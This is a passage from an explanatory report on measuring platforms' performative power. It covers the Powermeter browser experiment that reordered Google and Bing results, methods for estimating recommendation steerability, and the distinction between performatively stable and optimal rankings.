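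Chan and colleagues summarise their result as about 40% less engagement in the lower half of the feed. That figure is a drop in odds, the probability that someone chooses a post divided by the probability that they don't. In the raw counts, posts at ranks 6 to 10 received about 35% fewer selections than the first post. The difference between first and second place is less certain. When the screenshots left out the numbers of upvotes and comments, the interval for the drop in odds was 4% to 36%. When the screenshots included them, the interval included zero.

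Only 27 participants named a post's position as a reason for their choices. A post's rank also had no clear effect on how relevant, trustworthy or well made they thought it was. The order can affect people's choices without their noticing, so asking them about its influence is a poor way to measure performative power.

The study's weaknesses come mostly from the artificial page. Participants had to choose at least one post and chose 2.7 per feed on average, whereas a real visitor can scroll past all ten. They said which posts they would like to read but couldn't open them. Seventeen of the fifty posts were about politics, and some participants wrote that they were tired of the subject. Because the experiment put every post in first place equally often, it measured how much the top rank helps a typical post, which may differ from how much it helps the post Reddit itself had ranked first.

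Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026), in *Open Platform Field Experiments*, describe the trade-offs between methods. Mock pages give researchers precise control but lack realism. Simulations are easy to run on a large scale but depend on assumptions that often can't be tested. Browser extensions capture real behaviour on a real site, but they can raise legal and ethical problems and are hard to extend to many users. The researchers see another option in open platforms such as Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds and offer them to its users. An outsider could randomise the order of posts there without the company's cooperation. This would bound the power of a Bluesky feed but be weak evidence about the power of Google or YouTube.

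### Estimating steerability without an experiment

Sometimes nobody can run a randomised experiment and there are no narrow wins to compare. *Causal Inference out of Control* (Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) examines when an auditor could still learn a platform's influence from ordinary records. It defines this influence, called the steerability of consumption, as the average change in what people consume when the platform takes one action instead of another.

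The effect of recommendations is hard to measure because a recommender system reacts to its users. People who watch many videos about cryptocurrency get many recommendations for them, so the two rise together in the records whether or not the recommendations have any effect. The standard remedy is to compare people with the same history who received different recommendations. No such people exist if the system always responds to the same history in the same way, a problem statisticians call a lack of overlap.

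Cheng and colleagues model the process over time:

x_t = f(x_{t−1}) + g(u_{t−1}) + ξ_t

u_t = h(x_t) + r(u_{t−1})

In this model, x_t is what a user consumes in week t, u_t is what the platform recommends, and ξ_t is an outside shock, such as a news event. This ξ is unrelated to the one in the advert study. The auditor wants to know g, the effect of recommendations on the next week's consumption.

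Suppose that a user's hours of cryptocurrency videos each week equal 0.5 times last week's hours, plus 0.2 for each of last week's recommendations, plus a shock. Each week, the platform recommends one video per hour watched that week, plus half the number it recommended the week before. If all users had the same history until last week, the number of recommendations each user got last week depends only on that week's hours. Each extra hour last week then goes with 0.7 extra hours this week, of which 0.5 is habit and 0.2 comes from the extra recommendation. The auditor sees only the 0.7 and can't tell how much of it comes from habit and how much from recommendations.

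An earlier shock solves the problem. Suppose two users both watched 10 hours last week, but one had received 8 recommendations the week before and the other 4, because their earlier viewing had differed. The platform now recommends 8/2 + 10 = 14 videos to the first and 4/2 + 10 = 12 to the second. This week they watch 7.8 and 7.4 hours on average. Since both watched the same amount last week, the difference of 0.4 hours must come from the two extra recommendations, at 0.2 hours each. Cheng and colleagues prove that when the auditor sees only one step of history, shocks in two successive periods are enough to identify steerability, and fewer can leave it undetermined. If all relationships are linear and the auditor has longer records, one shock can be enough.

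The result depends on several assumptions:

- Only the most recent period matters directly. If the 8 earlier recommendations had created a lasting habit, the comparison between the two users would be misleading. Cheng and colleagues suggest including long-term habits in x.
- Effects add up. A recommendation adds the same amount of viewing for every user, whether or not she already likes the subject, so the model rules out the opposite reactions that can cancel in an average.
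- The shocks are independent of each other and of the starting point, and can push consumption to any level.
- The platform is responsive, which means that changes in consumption carry through smoothly to its actions and could lead it to any action the auditor wants to study.

The last assumption fits the number of recommended videos better than the order of results on a page. A search result can get more and more clicks for weeks without changing position, then suddenly overtake the one above it. The theorem therefore doesn't directly cover a swap of two results.

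Cheng and colleagues tested the approach on American avocado sales from 2015 to 2018, treating price as the platform's action and the quantity sold as consumption. When they controlled for one earlier observation of demand, they had data for every combination they needed, and estimated that demand was about 15% lower at high prices than at low ones. When they controlled for nine, half of the combinations had no high-price observations, and they could no longer calculate the effect. This supports their claim that a short history makes overlap easier. It is weaker evidence that a short history is sufficient, because nobody knows the true effect of price in these data. They also ran tests on synthetic data, where the true effect is known, but they generated those data from their own model.

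No platform was part of these tests. To apply the method to one, an auditor would need records of what each user saw and did over several periods, and the platform usually holds those records. A direct check would be to apply the method to records from a site that had also run a randomised experiment and compare the two estimates.

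## What did the browser experiment on Google and Bing find?

Auditors usually have to ask a platform for its records, but Mendler-Dünner and colleagues collected their own with a browser extension called Powermeter. It rearranged the results page on the user's computer after Google or Bing had sent it. The ranking algorithm stayed the same, but the user saw what a changed algorithm might have shown. When the extension moved Google's first result down two places, that result's share of the recorded clicks fell from 43% to about 16%.

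### How the extension worked

Powermeter, a Chrome extension, recognised a search from the page's web address. It hid the page before any results appeared, located the results, adverts and boxes in the page's code, and picked an arrangement at random. It then moved or hid elements to match and made the page visible. This usually took about 40 milliseconds, too short for people to notice. If the extension had not hidden the page first, someone on a slow connection might have glimpsed Google's own order before it changed.

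People often reload a results page or repeat a search, and a new random draw each time would have kept rearranging the results. The extension therefore stored each arrangement with a coded version of the user's number and query, and reused it when the user repeated the query.

The experiment had a control and six altered arrangements. "Ordinary results" here are the links the search engine ranks, as opposed to adverts and special panels. A shopping box is a panel at the top or right of the page that shows products from Google's own comparison shopping service.

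| Code | Change to the page |
|---|---|
| a0 | None (control) |
| a1 | Swap ordinary results 1 and 2 |
| a2 | Swap ordinary results 1 and 3 |
| a3 | Swap ordinary results 2 and 3 |
| a4 | Hide the shopping boxes and the adverts at the top |
| a5 | Hide the shopping boxes and the adverts at the top, and swap results 1 and 2 |
| a6 | Hide the shopping boxes only |

The researchers sometimes swap the codes a4 and a6 when discussing their results, but their list of arrangements matches the labels on their charts.

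The arrangements are milder versions of a change to Google's search that the European Commission had investigated. That change moved rival shopping sites down the page, often by several places, and gave Google's own shopping service a prominent box. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues kept their changes small partly because users react to poor results, which had forced an experiment on Bing during the Commission's investigation to stop after a week. In Powermeter's test on Bing, they used only the control and the swap of results 1 and 2, because their participants rarely searched there.

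At each click, the extension sent the researchers the position and type of the clicked element, the arrangement in use, and some facts about the page, such as whether it contained adverts. It never stored the query or the website the user visited. This protected participants' privacy, but it means nobody can sort the searches by subject or check whether people ended up on a better or worse page after a swap.

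### Whose clicks it recorded

The researchers recruited 85 people they trusted, in person or by email, and recorded their clicks from September 2023 to January 2024. The extension was in Chrome's store, but the researchers kept it unlisted so that everyone who installed it would first read about the study.

The researchers recorded 56,971 clicks and kept 45,625, or about 537 per participant. They dropped each person's first four days, when people might behave differently because they know they are being recorded. They also dropped clicks on pages where the extension could not reliably identify the elements it needed. The extension could not carry out swaps on those pages, so keeping the clicks would have added pages to the control group that had no counterpart in the other groups.

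Google accounted for 98.9% of the clicks and Bing for 1.1%. The researchers reported a Bing sample of about 600 searches, which matches 1.1% of the clicks before cleaning. After cleaning, 1.1% of the total would be about 500.

### Moving a result down the page

The table covers one result in each reordering. The shares marked "about" are calculated from the published values of the performativity gap, δ, and the distortion, β.

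| Reordering | Result followed | Share of recorded clicks | δ | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, swap 1 and 2 | First | 43% → 24% | −0.19 | 0.44 |
| Google, swap 1 and 3 | First | 43% → about 16% | −0.27 | 0.63 |
| Google, swap 2 and 3 | Second | about 15% → about 9% | −0.06 | 0.39 |
| Bing, swap 1 and 2 | First | about 49% → about 23% | −0.26 | 0.53 |

The paper's introduction gives the loss from the first swap as 42%, not 44%, but the difference is too small to matter.

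The second result lost only 6 percentage points when it moved down, because it had few clicks to lose. Its β of 0.39 was still nearly as high as the first result's 0.44.

The two-place move gives the strongest bound on performative power. If the outcome is a click on Google's usual first result and the population is the recorded clicks, P is at least 0.27, before allowing for sampling error. Under the summed distance, the bound doubles to 0.54, because each record contains exactly one click.

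By these figures, roughly two thirds of the first result's lead over the second came from its position. In Google's own order, the first result received 43% of clicks and the second about 15%, a lead of 28 points. When the first result was moved to second place, it received 24%, so position accounts for 19 of those points. The other 9 are the difference between that 24% and the 15% the original second result received in the same place. The split is approximate because a different result was on top in each case and could have taken more or fewer of the clicks.

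Quality still mattered. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues report that the result originally ranked first drew more clicks in the top position than the second or third result did when moved there. But whichever result was on top received the most clicks on average, so they call all the tested rankings close to performatively stable.

The same numbers provide a small test of the position-based click model, in which position multiplies every result's clicks by the same factor. The first result kept 24/43, or 56%, of its clicks in second place and 16/43, or 37%, in third. Under the model, any result that moves from second to third should then keep 37/56, or about two thirds, of its clicks, for a β of 0.33. The measured value for the second result was 0.39. For a result with 15% of the clicks, the gap is about 1 in 100 total clicks, so the model is fairly accurate here.

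The effect looks larger on Bing than on Google, but the sample is too small to establish a difference. The researchers suggest that the effect could be larger on Bing because its additional adverts and special panels put more space between the ordinary results. If the two arrangements on Bing had about 275 clicks each, the 95% margin of error on the 26-point drop would be about 8 points either way, so the true drop could be as small as Google's 19 points. The drop on Bing is still large enough to rule out no effect, provided that the searches did not come mainly from a few unusual people.

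### Adverts and shopping boxes

A search engine can also take clicks from a result without changing its rank by placing something eye-catching nearby. On Google pages with a shopping box, the box received 22.4% of the clicks. On Google pages with adverts, the adverts received close to 30%. The effect across all searches was smaller because a large share of pages had neither.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues then looked only at searches for which Google had chosen to show a shopping box. They reported four distortions for the first ordinary result:

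| Change | β |
|---|---|
| Add the box | 0.23 |
| Add the adverts and the box | 0.44 |
| Add the box and swap results 1 and 2 | 0.53 |
| Add the adverts and the box, and swap results 1 and 2 | 0.66 |

Each β compares two versions of the page. The last change lowered the first result's share of clicks by 25 percentage points, or 66%, so its share must have been about 38% with the adverts and box hidden. The same calculation with the other values gives about 27% with only the box hidden, 21% on Google's own page, and 13% on Google's page with the top two results swapped.

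The first result lost about 17 points when the adverts and box were added, almost as much as when it was moved down one place on a page without them. With both changes it lost 25 points, which is more than with either change alone but less than the two losses added together, because a result that has already lost nearly half its clicks has fewer left to lose. In proportional terms, the two effects nearly multiply. The adverts and box left the first result with 56% of its clicks, and the swap then left it with about 61% of those, or 34% of its original clicks.

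The extension could hide elements but not add them, so the researchers inferred the effect of adding a box from the effect of removing one. This inference is reasonable for pages where Google already shows a box, but weaker for other pages, because Google presumably shows shopping boxes when it expects people to want to buy something. A box of products above the results for a medical question might attract hardly any clicks. Hiding a box at the top of the page also moves everything below it up the screen, so the measured effect combines the box's own appeal with the effect of pushing the first result further down.

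These estimates also come from few searches. Pages with a shopping box made up 3.2% of the events, or roughly 1,450 clicks. If the extension used all seven arrangements equally often, each would have about 200 clicks. The 6-point difference between hiding and showing the box would then have a margin of error of about 8 points, so the figure of 0.23 for the box alone is very uncertain. The 17-point and 25-point losses are well above their margins of error.

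How much these effects add to P depends on the population. A loss of 25 points on 3.2% of the recorded clicks averages out to less than 1 point across all of them. For a shopping site that gets most of its visitors from such searches, the relevant figure is the full 25 points. The researchers use the 66% distortion to calculate how much of such a site's traffic Google could redirect.

Gleason, Hu and colleagues (2023) studied boxes and adverts without changing the page. In *Google the gatekeeper*, they used records of people's real searches to examine twelve elements of Google's results page, including shopping adverts. They measured clicks on Google's own sites and on other companies' sites, as well as time spent on the page. This kind of study can cover elements that an extension would struggle to remove cleanly. But people who see shopping adverts have usually typed different queries from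 people who don't, so the researchers had to correct for such differences statistically. Powermeter's random assignment removes that problem for the few elements it covers.

### When the order mattered more

The researchers also split the Google searches into groups to see where swapping results 1 and 2 had the largest effect. On pages with adverts or boxes, the first result lost fewer percentage points, but its β was about the same as on other pages. It started with fewer clicks there and lost a similar share of them. The β tended to be higher when a specialised result (a panel that is neither an advert nor an ordinary link) stood between the two swapped results, so that the swap moved the first result further down the screen.

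Google used to print the number of matching pages above its results, for example "About 323,000,000 results". The researchers took searches without adverts or boxes, sorted them by this number into five equal groups, and found that β rose with the number of matches. They suspect that when many pages match a query, the top ones are about equally good, so people have less reason to look past the first.

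This explanation is plausible, but the experiment randomised only the arrangement, not the number of matching pages, and searches with many matches may differ from the others in other ways. Someone looking for a particular research paper will probably recognise it even if it is in second place, whereas someone looking for a restaurant in an unfamiliar city may accept whatever comes first. If searches for a particular item also tend to have fewer matches, β would rise with the number of matches even if that number had no effect on clicks. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues state that these comparisons are not causal.

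### Searches that ended without a click

All of these figures are shares of clicks, although the paper's formula for the click-through rate divides by the number of searches that received an arrangement. The "57,000 search queries" in the paper's introduction are the 56,971 clicks in its results. The extension records the number of clicks under each arrangement, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Powermeter* page in the Chrome store. Someone who clicked two results was probably counted twice.

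For the swaps, leaving out searches without a click affects δ more than β. Suppose 60% of searches end in one click, whatever the order. The first result's 43% of clicks is then 25.8% of all searches, and its 24% after the swap is 14.4%. δ shrinks in size from −0.19 to about −0.11, and the bound on P shrinks with it, but β is still 0.44.

The distortion changes only if the new order affects whether people click at all. If the swap lowered the share of searches with a click from 60% to 57%, the first result would be clicked in 13.7% of searches and β would be 0.47. A larger change to the order could easily lower that share. When Joachims and colleagues reversed Google's results, the students in their study clicked less often.

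The problem is more serious for the shopping box. Suppose pages with a box get 1,000 clicks, 224 on the box and 210 on the first result. If the box is hidden and everyone who would have clicked it leaves without clicking anything, the first result still gets 210 clicks, but out of 776, so its share rises to 27%. If those 224 people instead click on the rest of the page in the same proportions as everyone else, the first result gets about 271 clicks out of 1,000, which is also 27%.

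The share derived from the published distortions is also about 27%. The data are therefore equally consistent with the box taking clicks from the first result and with it attracting people who would otherwise have clicked nothing. The researchers conclude that the box's clicks come mostly from the ordinary results. This may be true, but click shares alone cannot establish it. The same doubt applies to the adverts.

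Random assignment partly solves this problem. Each arrangement should receive a known fraction of the searches, so if hiding the box reduced clicking overall, that group should have fewer clicks than its fraction predicts. Recording every search would be better, and a later experiment that hid Google's AI-written summaries did track searches without clicks.

Other evidence suggests that the missing searches matter. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026) compares ways of judging changes to a search service, including a prediction of "good abandonment", in which people leave without clicking because the page already answered their question. In one test of a new ranking model, the click measures improved while predicted good abandonment fell. In a test of different ranking weights, a click measure got worse while predicted good abandonment rose. A model predicted whether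 users were satisfied, without reports from the users themselves, but the results show how a click log can miss some effects of a new ranking.

### Would other people react in the same way?

The 85 participants are a convenience sample, meaning people the researchers could easily reach. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues explain in their preprint that this amounts to a cluster sample, because they sampled people, each of whom contributed hundreds of searches. Two searches by the same person are likely to be more alike than two by strangers, so 45,625 clicks from 85 people provide less information than one click each from 45,625 people.

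The published error bars do not fully reflect this. The researchers computed them with a bootstrap, which recalculates a result on many random redraws of the data to see how much it varies. According to the preprint, the error bars cover variation in the sample of queries, and accounting for variation between people would need a further correction. The researchers conjecture that this correction is small, because they expect the effect of position to differ more between kinds of search than between users.

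A rough calculation supports them on the main result. Each participant saw many arrangements, so general habits, such as always clicking the first link, largely cancel out when the groups are compared. People still vary in how strongly they react to the swap. Suppose their reactions have a standard deviation of 10 points around the average of 19. With 85 people who search equally often, this variation adds a standard error of 10/√85, or about 1.1 points, so the position effect would still be far from zero. A few very heavy searchers would increase the error, but they would have to be extremely unusual to produce the whole effect.

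No such calculation can establish whether the participants resemble other users. The extension covered Google's international, German and Swiss sites and Bing's main site, and it worked only in Chrome on a computer. Phone screens show fewer results at once, so position may matter more on phones. The researchers collected participants' ages and languages, which would let them give more weight to underrepresented groups, but this cannot correct for traits they did not ask about, such as experience with search engines. The European Commission's decision provides some outside support for the size of the effect, as it reports a similar loss for a two-place move among different users in the United Kingdom.

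The participants also knew that the extension would rearrange their results, even if they didn't notice individual changes. Anyone who remembered this might have read further down than usual, which would make the measured position effect too small.

The experiment also measured only immediate reactions. If the extension used all seven arrangements equally often on Google, it reordered the top results in four out of seven searches. Over several months, participants could have learned that the first result had become less reliable and begun to read further down every page, including the control pages. The extension recorded when each click happened, so researchers could check whether the effect shrank from the first month to the last, which would suggest that people had adapted.

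Even a stable effect would not show what would happen after a permanent change, because some users might switch to another search engine and website owners might buy adverts or rewrite their pages.

### Attempts to repeat it

The project page in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Soziale Grundlagen der Informatik* listings shows only the 2024 paper and no follow-up. Installing the extension is no longer enough to repeat the study. It was last updated in May 2024, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues say in the preprint that they switched the experiment off in that version and no longer adapt the software to changes in Google's page. The code is still open to inspection, so another team could rebuild it.

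The original click data is not public either. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues collected only what their question required and never intended to publish it. Outsiders therefore cannot count the clicks under each arrangement, compare early and late reactions, or recalculate the error bars by participant. The large effect of moving the first result agrees with earlier experiments on position. But the exact percentages for Google, especially those for adverts and shopping boxes, come from this one study.

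## When is a ranking performatively stable, and how is that tested?

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues described all the rankings in their browser experiment as close to performatively stable, meaning that each ranking looked best, or nearly best, when judged by the clicks it produced. Stability is a weak property, because two opposite orders of the same results can both be stable.

### Two ways for a model to be best

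Juan Perdomo and colleagues defined performative stability and performative optimality in 2020. Both definitions compare a model θ with every alternative φ that the platform could use. D(θ) stands for the data people produce when θ is in use, and Risk(φ, D(θ)) for the average loss of φ on those data. Then:

θ is performatively stable if Risk(θ, D(θ)) ≤ Risk(φ, D(θ)) for every φ

θ is performatively optimal if Risk(θ, D(θ)) ≤ Risk(φ, D(φ)) for every φ

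A model θ is stable if no alternative does better on the data that θ produced, and optimal if no alternative does better on the data that the alternative would itself produce. If the choice of model doesn't affect anyone's behaviour, all of these data are the same and the two definitions coincide. Otherwise, neither property implies the other.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. In a simplified version, suppose the chance of heads is 0.7 + 0.2 × (forecast − 0.5), and the loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, which is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. If the forecast is 0.75, the chance of heads is also 0.75. No other forecast has a lower average loss on those tosses than 0.1875, the loss for 0.75, so 0.75 is stable.

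The optimal forecast is about 0.83. It is too high, because the coin then lands heads only 77% of the time, but its average loss, 0.1833, is slightly lower than the stable forecast's. The high forecast makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. The optimal forecast isn't stable, because anyone who looked at its record would want to lower it to 0.77.

### One check is easy and the other is hard

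Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a simple check for stability. The platform deploys a model, collects data, finds the alternative with the lowest loss on those data, and checks whether the deployed model does at least as well. The check needs data from only one deployed model. If the data are limited, the platform should choose the alternative on one part of the log and compare the two models on another, so that chance doesn't favour the alternative.

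A platform can't test for optimality this way, because the data collected under one model generally don't show how another would perform once people had reacted to it. The platform can pass the stability check every month and never find out that a better model exists.

Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, compare a stable model to a person in an echo chamber, who hears only opinions that confirm their own. They prove that the only stable model can be the worst available, and that there is no limit to how much worse it can be than the best.

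Their example is a formula that can be read as describing a platform that chooses how heavily to promote a type of video, on a scale from 0 to 10. Viewers' interest in the videos equals 0.8 times the promotion, and the platform earns promotion × interest, minus a cost of half the promotion squared. If the platform doesn't promote the videos at all, nobody is interested in them, and it would infer from its data that promotion would waste money. Zero promotion is therefore stable, but it is also the least profitable choice. It earns the platform 0, while promoting the videos at full strength would earn 80 − 50 = 30.

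Full promotion isn't stable either. Interest is then 8, so a promotion of 8 would appear to earn 64 − 32 = 32. But if the platform cut its promotion to 8, interest would fall to 6.4 and it would earn only 19.2. At every positive level of promotion, the data make a cut look profitable, so zero is the only stable choice. If the scale ran to 100 instead of 10, full promotion would earn 3,000 and zero promotion would still earn nothing.

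Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models lie close together under certain conditions, including a weak enough response from the population. Miller and colleagues point out that this guarantee is often too loose to be useful. In the promotion example, it guarantees only that the stable and optimal choices are at most 16 apart, on a scale from 0 to 10.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecast can pass every statistical test on the data it produces and still have the highest loss of any forecast. For example, an event might happen with exactly the probability that someone forecasts. If the forecast is always 50%, it matches the event's frequency but doesn't help predict when the event will happen. Its average squared loss is 0.25. A forecast of 100% would also come true, and its loss would be zero.

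### Both orders of a two-result page can be stable

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues mention stability only briefly and don't specify a loss or a test for rankings. The version below is a reconstruction, not their method. If a platform ranks results by recorded clicks, with the most-clicked first, its ranking is stable when the clicks it collects while showing that ranking produce the same order.

For the two-result page, where A has an appeal of 0.5 and B an appeal of 0.6, the position-based model gives these rates per search:

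| Order shown | Clicks on A | Clicks on B | Order the clicks suggest | Total clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 0.50 | 0.30 | A first | 0.80 |
| B first | 0.25 | 0.60 | B first | 0.85 |

Both orders are stable, but only B first is optimal. If a platform started with A first, every new batch of clicks would confirm that choice, and the platform would keep getting 5 fewer clicks per 100 searches than it would with B first.

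Strictly, stability and optimality should be judged by the same loss, but the table uses the order of the clicks for stability and their total for optimality. The conclusion is the same if the platform uses the earlier loss for both, counting 1 for every search without a click on the first result. In the log collected with A first, A first still has the lower estimated loss. In the log collected with B first, the estimated loss is 0.75 for A first and 0.40 for B first. Each order therefore has the lower estimated loss on its own data, and B first has the lower loss in use.

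The choice of objective matters more under the cascade model, in which users stop at their first click. Both orders are again stable, but each now produces 0.80 clicks per search, because a user who finds either result attractive will click one of them whichever is listed first. Both orders therefore maximize total clicks, but listing B first still produces more clicks on the first result.

### How large a difference in appeal the test can detect

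The position-based model also shows when a bad order will fail the test. Write e₁ and e₂ for the chances that a user looks at positions 1 and 2, and r_A and r_B for the appeal of the two results. With A first, the platform records e₁ × r_A clicks on A and e₂ × r_B on B. A first is therefore stable if:

e₁ × r_A ≥ e₂ × r_B, which is the same as r_A / r_B ≥ e₂ / e₁

With B first, the same reasoning gives:

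e₁ × r_B ≥ e₂ × r_A, which is the same as r_A / r_B ≤ e₁ / e₂

Both orders are stable when both conditions hold:

e₂ / e₁ ≤ r_A / r_B ≤ e₁ / e₂

On the two-result page, e₂ / e₁ is 0.5, so both orders are stable as long as neither result has more than twice the appeal of the other. The ratio of A's appeal to B's is 0.5 / 0.6, or about 0.83, well within that range. If A's appeal were only 0.2, the ratio would be 0.33. With A first, the platform would record 0.20 clicks on A and 0.30 on B, and would discover that it had ranked them in the wrong order.

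This range widens as the position effect gets stronger. If users looked at both positions equally often, e₂ / e₁ would be 1, and the more appealing result would always get more clicks.

Longer lists can have many stable orders. Suppose three results have appeals of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and users look at the three positions with probabilities 1, 0.5 and 0.25. Each step down the page halves attention, but the most appealing result is only 1.5 times as appealing as the least appealing, so all six orders are stable. The best order yields 0.95 clicks per search, and the worst, its reverse, yields 0.80.

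The test is harder to pass further down the page if attention falls more slowly there. If users look at position 9 almost as often as position 8, the result in position 9 will get more clicks even if it is only slightly more appealing than the one above it. But the platform may take a long time to detect this, because results that far down get few clicks.

As long as users look at higher positions more often, a ranking in order of appeal always passes the test, because a result with both the better position and the greater appeal can't receive fewer clicks than the one below it. If a result gets more clicks than the one above it despite its worse position, it must be more appealing, and swapping the two will increase total clicks. So under this model, a platform can use its click log as evidence for swapping two results, but not as evidence that the current order is correct.

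A stable order may not exist if a high position puts people off. Suppose half of users skip the first result because they mistake it for an advert, but all of them look at the second. If A and B both have an appeal of 0.5, whichever is first gets 0.25 clicks per search and the other gets 0.50, so a platform that ranks by clicks would keep swapping them. The platform could avoid this by showing each order half the time, since both results would then average 0.375 clicks per search and neither would look better.

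Many theorems about reaching stable points don't apply directly to rankings, because they assume that a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that this assumption commonly fails when a decision depends on whether a prediction crosses a threshold. Likewise, if a page's score rises from just below its neighbour's to just above it, the two swap places and their clicks change abruptly.

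Feedback from sources other than position can also support several outcomes. *Popularity Signals in Trial-Offer Markets with Social Influence and Position Bias* (2015) models a shop in which customers see how popular each product is. The strength of this signal is the product's market share raised to some power. If the power is between 0 and 1 and the shop keeps its products in fixed positions, the market always settles on the same shares, which depend only on quality. If the power is above 1, one product often takes the whole market, and which one depends on the starting conditions.

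For example, if a product has four times the sales of its rival, a power of 0.5 reduces its advantage in the signal to a factor of 2, while a power of 2 increases it to a factor of 16. The ratio e₁ / e₂ has a similar role on the two-result page, where a strong position effect can keep the less appealing result ranked first.

### What the clicks on Google showed

Powermeter provides a rough estimate of e₂ / e₁ for Google, where the first result kept about 56% (24/43) of its clicks when moved to second place. If the position-based model holds and the total number of clicks stays about the same, e₂ / e₁ is about 0.56. Any result with more than about 56% of the leader's appeal would then get more clicks than the leader if the two swapped places.

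Google's second result seems to clear this threshold narrowly. It received about 15% of clicks in second place, while the first result received 24% when moved there, so the second result had a little over 60% of the first result's appeal. The model predicts that the second result would get about 27% of clicks if the two were swapped, slightly more than the first result's 24%. The threshold for the third result is lower. The first result received about 16% of clicks when moved to third place, so a third result with more than about 37% of its appeal would get more clicks than it if the two were swapped.

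These predictions match the experiment's finding that the result shown first received the most clicks on average, both in Google's own order and in all three reordered versions. Swapping results 2 and 3 left Google's first result on top, so that version adds little. The other two swaps are more informative because they moved Google's second or third result to the top, where it received more clicks than Google's first result. A platform that had started with either of those orders and looked only at its own clicks would have had no reason to replace the top result.

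The researchers say only that the rankings are "close to" stable, and the finding doesn't justify a stronger claim. Full stability requires every result to get at least as many clicks as the one below it, and the fact that the top result gets the most clicks doesn't show that the rest are in order.

When results 1 and 3 were swapped, the original top result still received about 16% of clicks in third place. The second result, which didn't move, normally gets about 15%. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues report that it gained from the swap but don't state by how much. If it gained less than about 1 percentage point, the result in third place had more clicks than the one above it, and the order was not stable.

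The experiment could hardly show which of two such closely matched results gets more clicks. If the extension used its seven arrangements equally often, each had about 6,400 clicks on Google. For two results with about 15% of the clicks each, the margin of error on the difference would be about 1.4 percentage points, and somewhat larger after accounting for all the clicks coming from 85 people.

Even a clear result would have covered only immediate reactions, and a ranking that passes the test at first could fail it after people adapt.

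### Signs that Google's order was still better

If several orders are nearly stable, stability can't explain why Google should prefer its own order. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues give two other reasons to think Google's order reflects relevance better than the alternatives, but the published passage mixes up the arrangements.

The first reason is that Google's original top result received more clicks in first place than the second or third result did when the extension moved them there. The passage labels these arrangements with codes that don't match the paper's own list. It uses the code for swapping results 1 and 3 when the second result is on top, and the code for swapping results 2 and 3 when the third is on top. In the list, swapping results 1 and 2 puts the second result first, and swapping results 1 and 3 puts the third first.

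This is good evidence about appeal. All three results appeared in the same position, and the extension chose the arrangement at random, so differences in position or in the type of search can't explain the gap. The gap is less direct evidence about relevance, which can differ from appeal. The stability check could not have revealed the difference, because the comparison requires data from several arrangements and the check uses data from only one.

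The second reason is that the second result gained clicks under one of the rearrangements. In the passage, this is the swap of results 2 and 3, but that swap moved the second result down, and it lost 39% of its clicks. The researchers must mean the swap of results 1 and 3, which kept the second result in place and put the third result above it. If people read from the top down, the gain suggests that the third result took fewer clicks in first place than the first result usually does, leaving more for the second.

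Because the figures are shares of clicks, the second result's gain could also come from a fall in total clicks. Suppose 1,000 searches usually lead to 600 clicks, of which 93 go to the second result. If the swap reduces the total to 560 and the second result still gets 93, its share rises from 15.5% to 16.6%. This would still count in favour of Google's order, since people would be clicking less when the original third result was on top, but it would not show that the second result picked up clicks that the leader had lost.

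Google's own order drew more clicks on the first result than the two orders that put a different result first. That doesn't show that Google's order is performatively optimal, because the experiment tested only four of the six possible orders of the top three results, and Google could also have moved a result from further down the page to the top.

### Stable compared with what?

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also call the rankings close to stable only with respect to "non-personalized reranking", which means one fixed change of positions for every query and user. A ranking can be stable against such changes and still be a poor choice for a large share of searches.

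Suppose result A is a bicycle shop and result B is a repair guide. Half of the queries come from people who want to buy a bicycle and half from people who want to repair one. As before, everyone looks at position 1 and half look at position 2. If the platform always puts A first, it records the following rates:

| Type of query | Appeal of A | Appeal of B | Clicks on A | Clicks on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
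| Buying | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Repairing | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| All queries | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Across all queries, A gets twice as many clicks as B, so ranking A first is stable if the only alternative is to swap the two results for everyone. It is also optimal among the fixed orders, because ranking B first everywhere would produce the same total of 0.75 clicks per search. But on repair queries, B gets twice as many clicks as A despite its lower position. A platform that could choose a separate order for each type of query would rank B first for repairs and reach 0.90 clicks per search.

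A claim that a ranking is stable or optimal is incomplete unless it states the class of alternatives. Perdomo (2025) defines stability relative to a stated benchmark class. A ranking that is stable against one class is also stable against any subset of it, but not necessarily against a larger class. If the class contains only the current ranking, that ranking is automatically stable.

A larger class makes the test stricter but doesn't always identify the best ranking. It does in the bicycle example, because the shop and the guide differ so much in appeal within each type of query that a wrong order shows up in the clicks. If the appeals were 0.5 and 0.6 for one type of query and 0.6 and 0.5 for the other, the position effect would hide a wrong order within each type as well, and all four combinations of orders would be stable.

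The experiment on Google covered a very narrow class of rankings. Google can choose a different order for each query, while the extension applied the same swap to every query it assigned to a given arrangement. The average could easily hide searches in which the top result would keep most of its clicks if moved to second place, such as searches for one particular website, and it could also hide searches in which Google's own order was wrong. The extension never stored the queries, so nobody can now repeat the check for each type of search.

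Google itself could run that check, but it would have to allow for chance. If two results are equally likely to attract a click in their current positions, the lower one will get more clicks in about half of small samples. A platform that tested thousands of queries with a few dozen clicks each would find many apparent mistakes, most of which would disappear with more data. It would have to group similar queries or require a clear lead before making a swap.

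### One large platform or many small ones

The number of platforms may also affect whether they choose stable or optimal models. Hardt and colleagues examine this in their model of equal firms, which all have the same loss and which people choose at random. They look for an equilibrium, where no firm could reduce its loss by changing its model while the others keep theirs. Each firm takes into account how people would react to a change, unlike a firm that only learns from its records.

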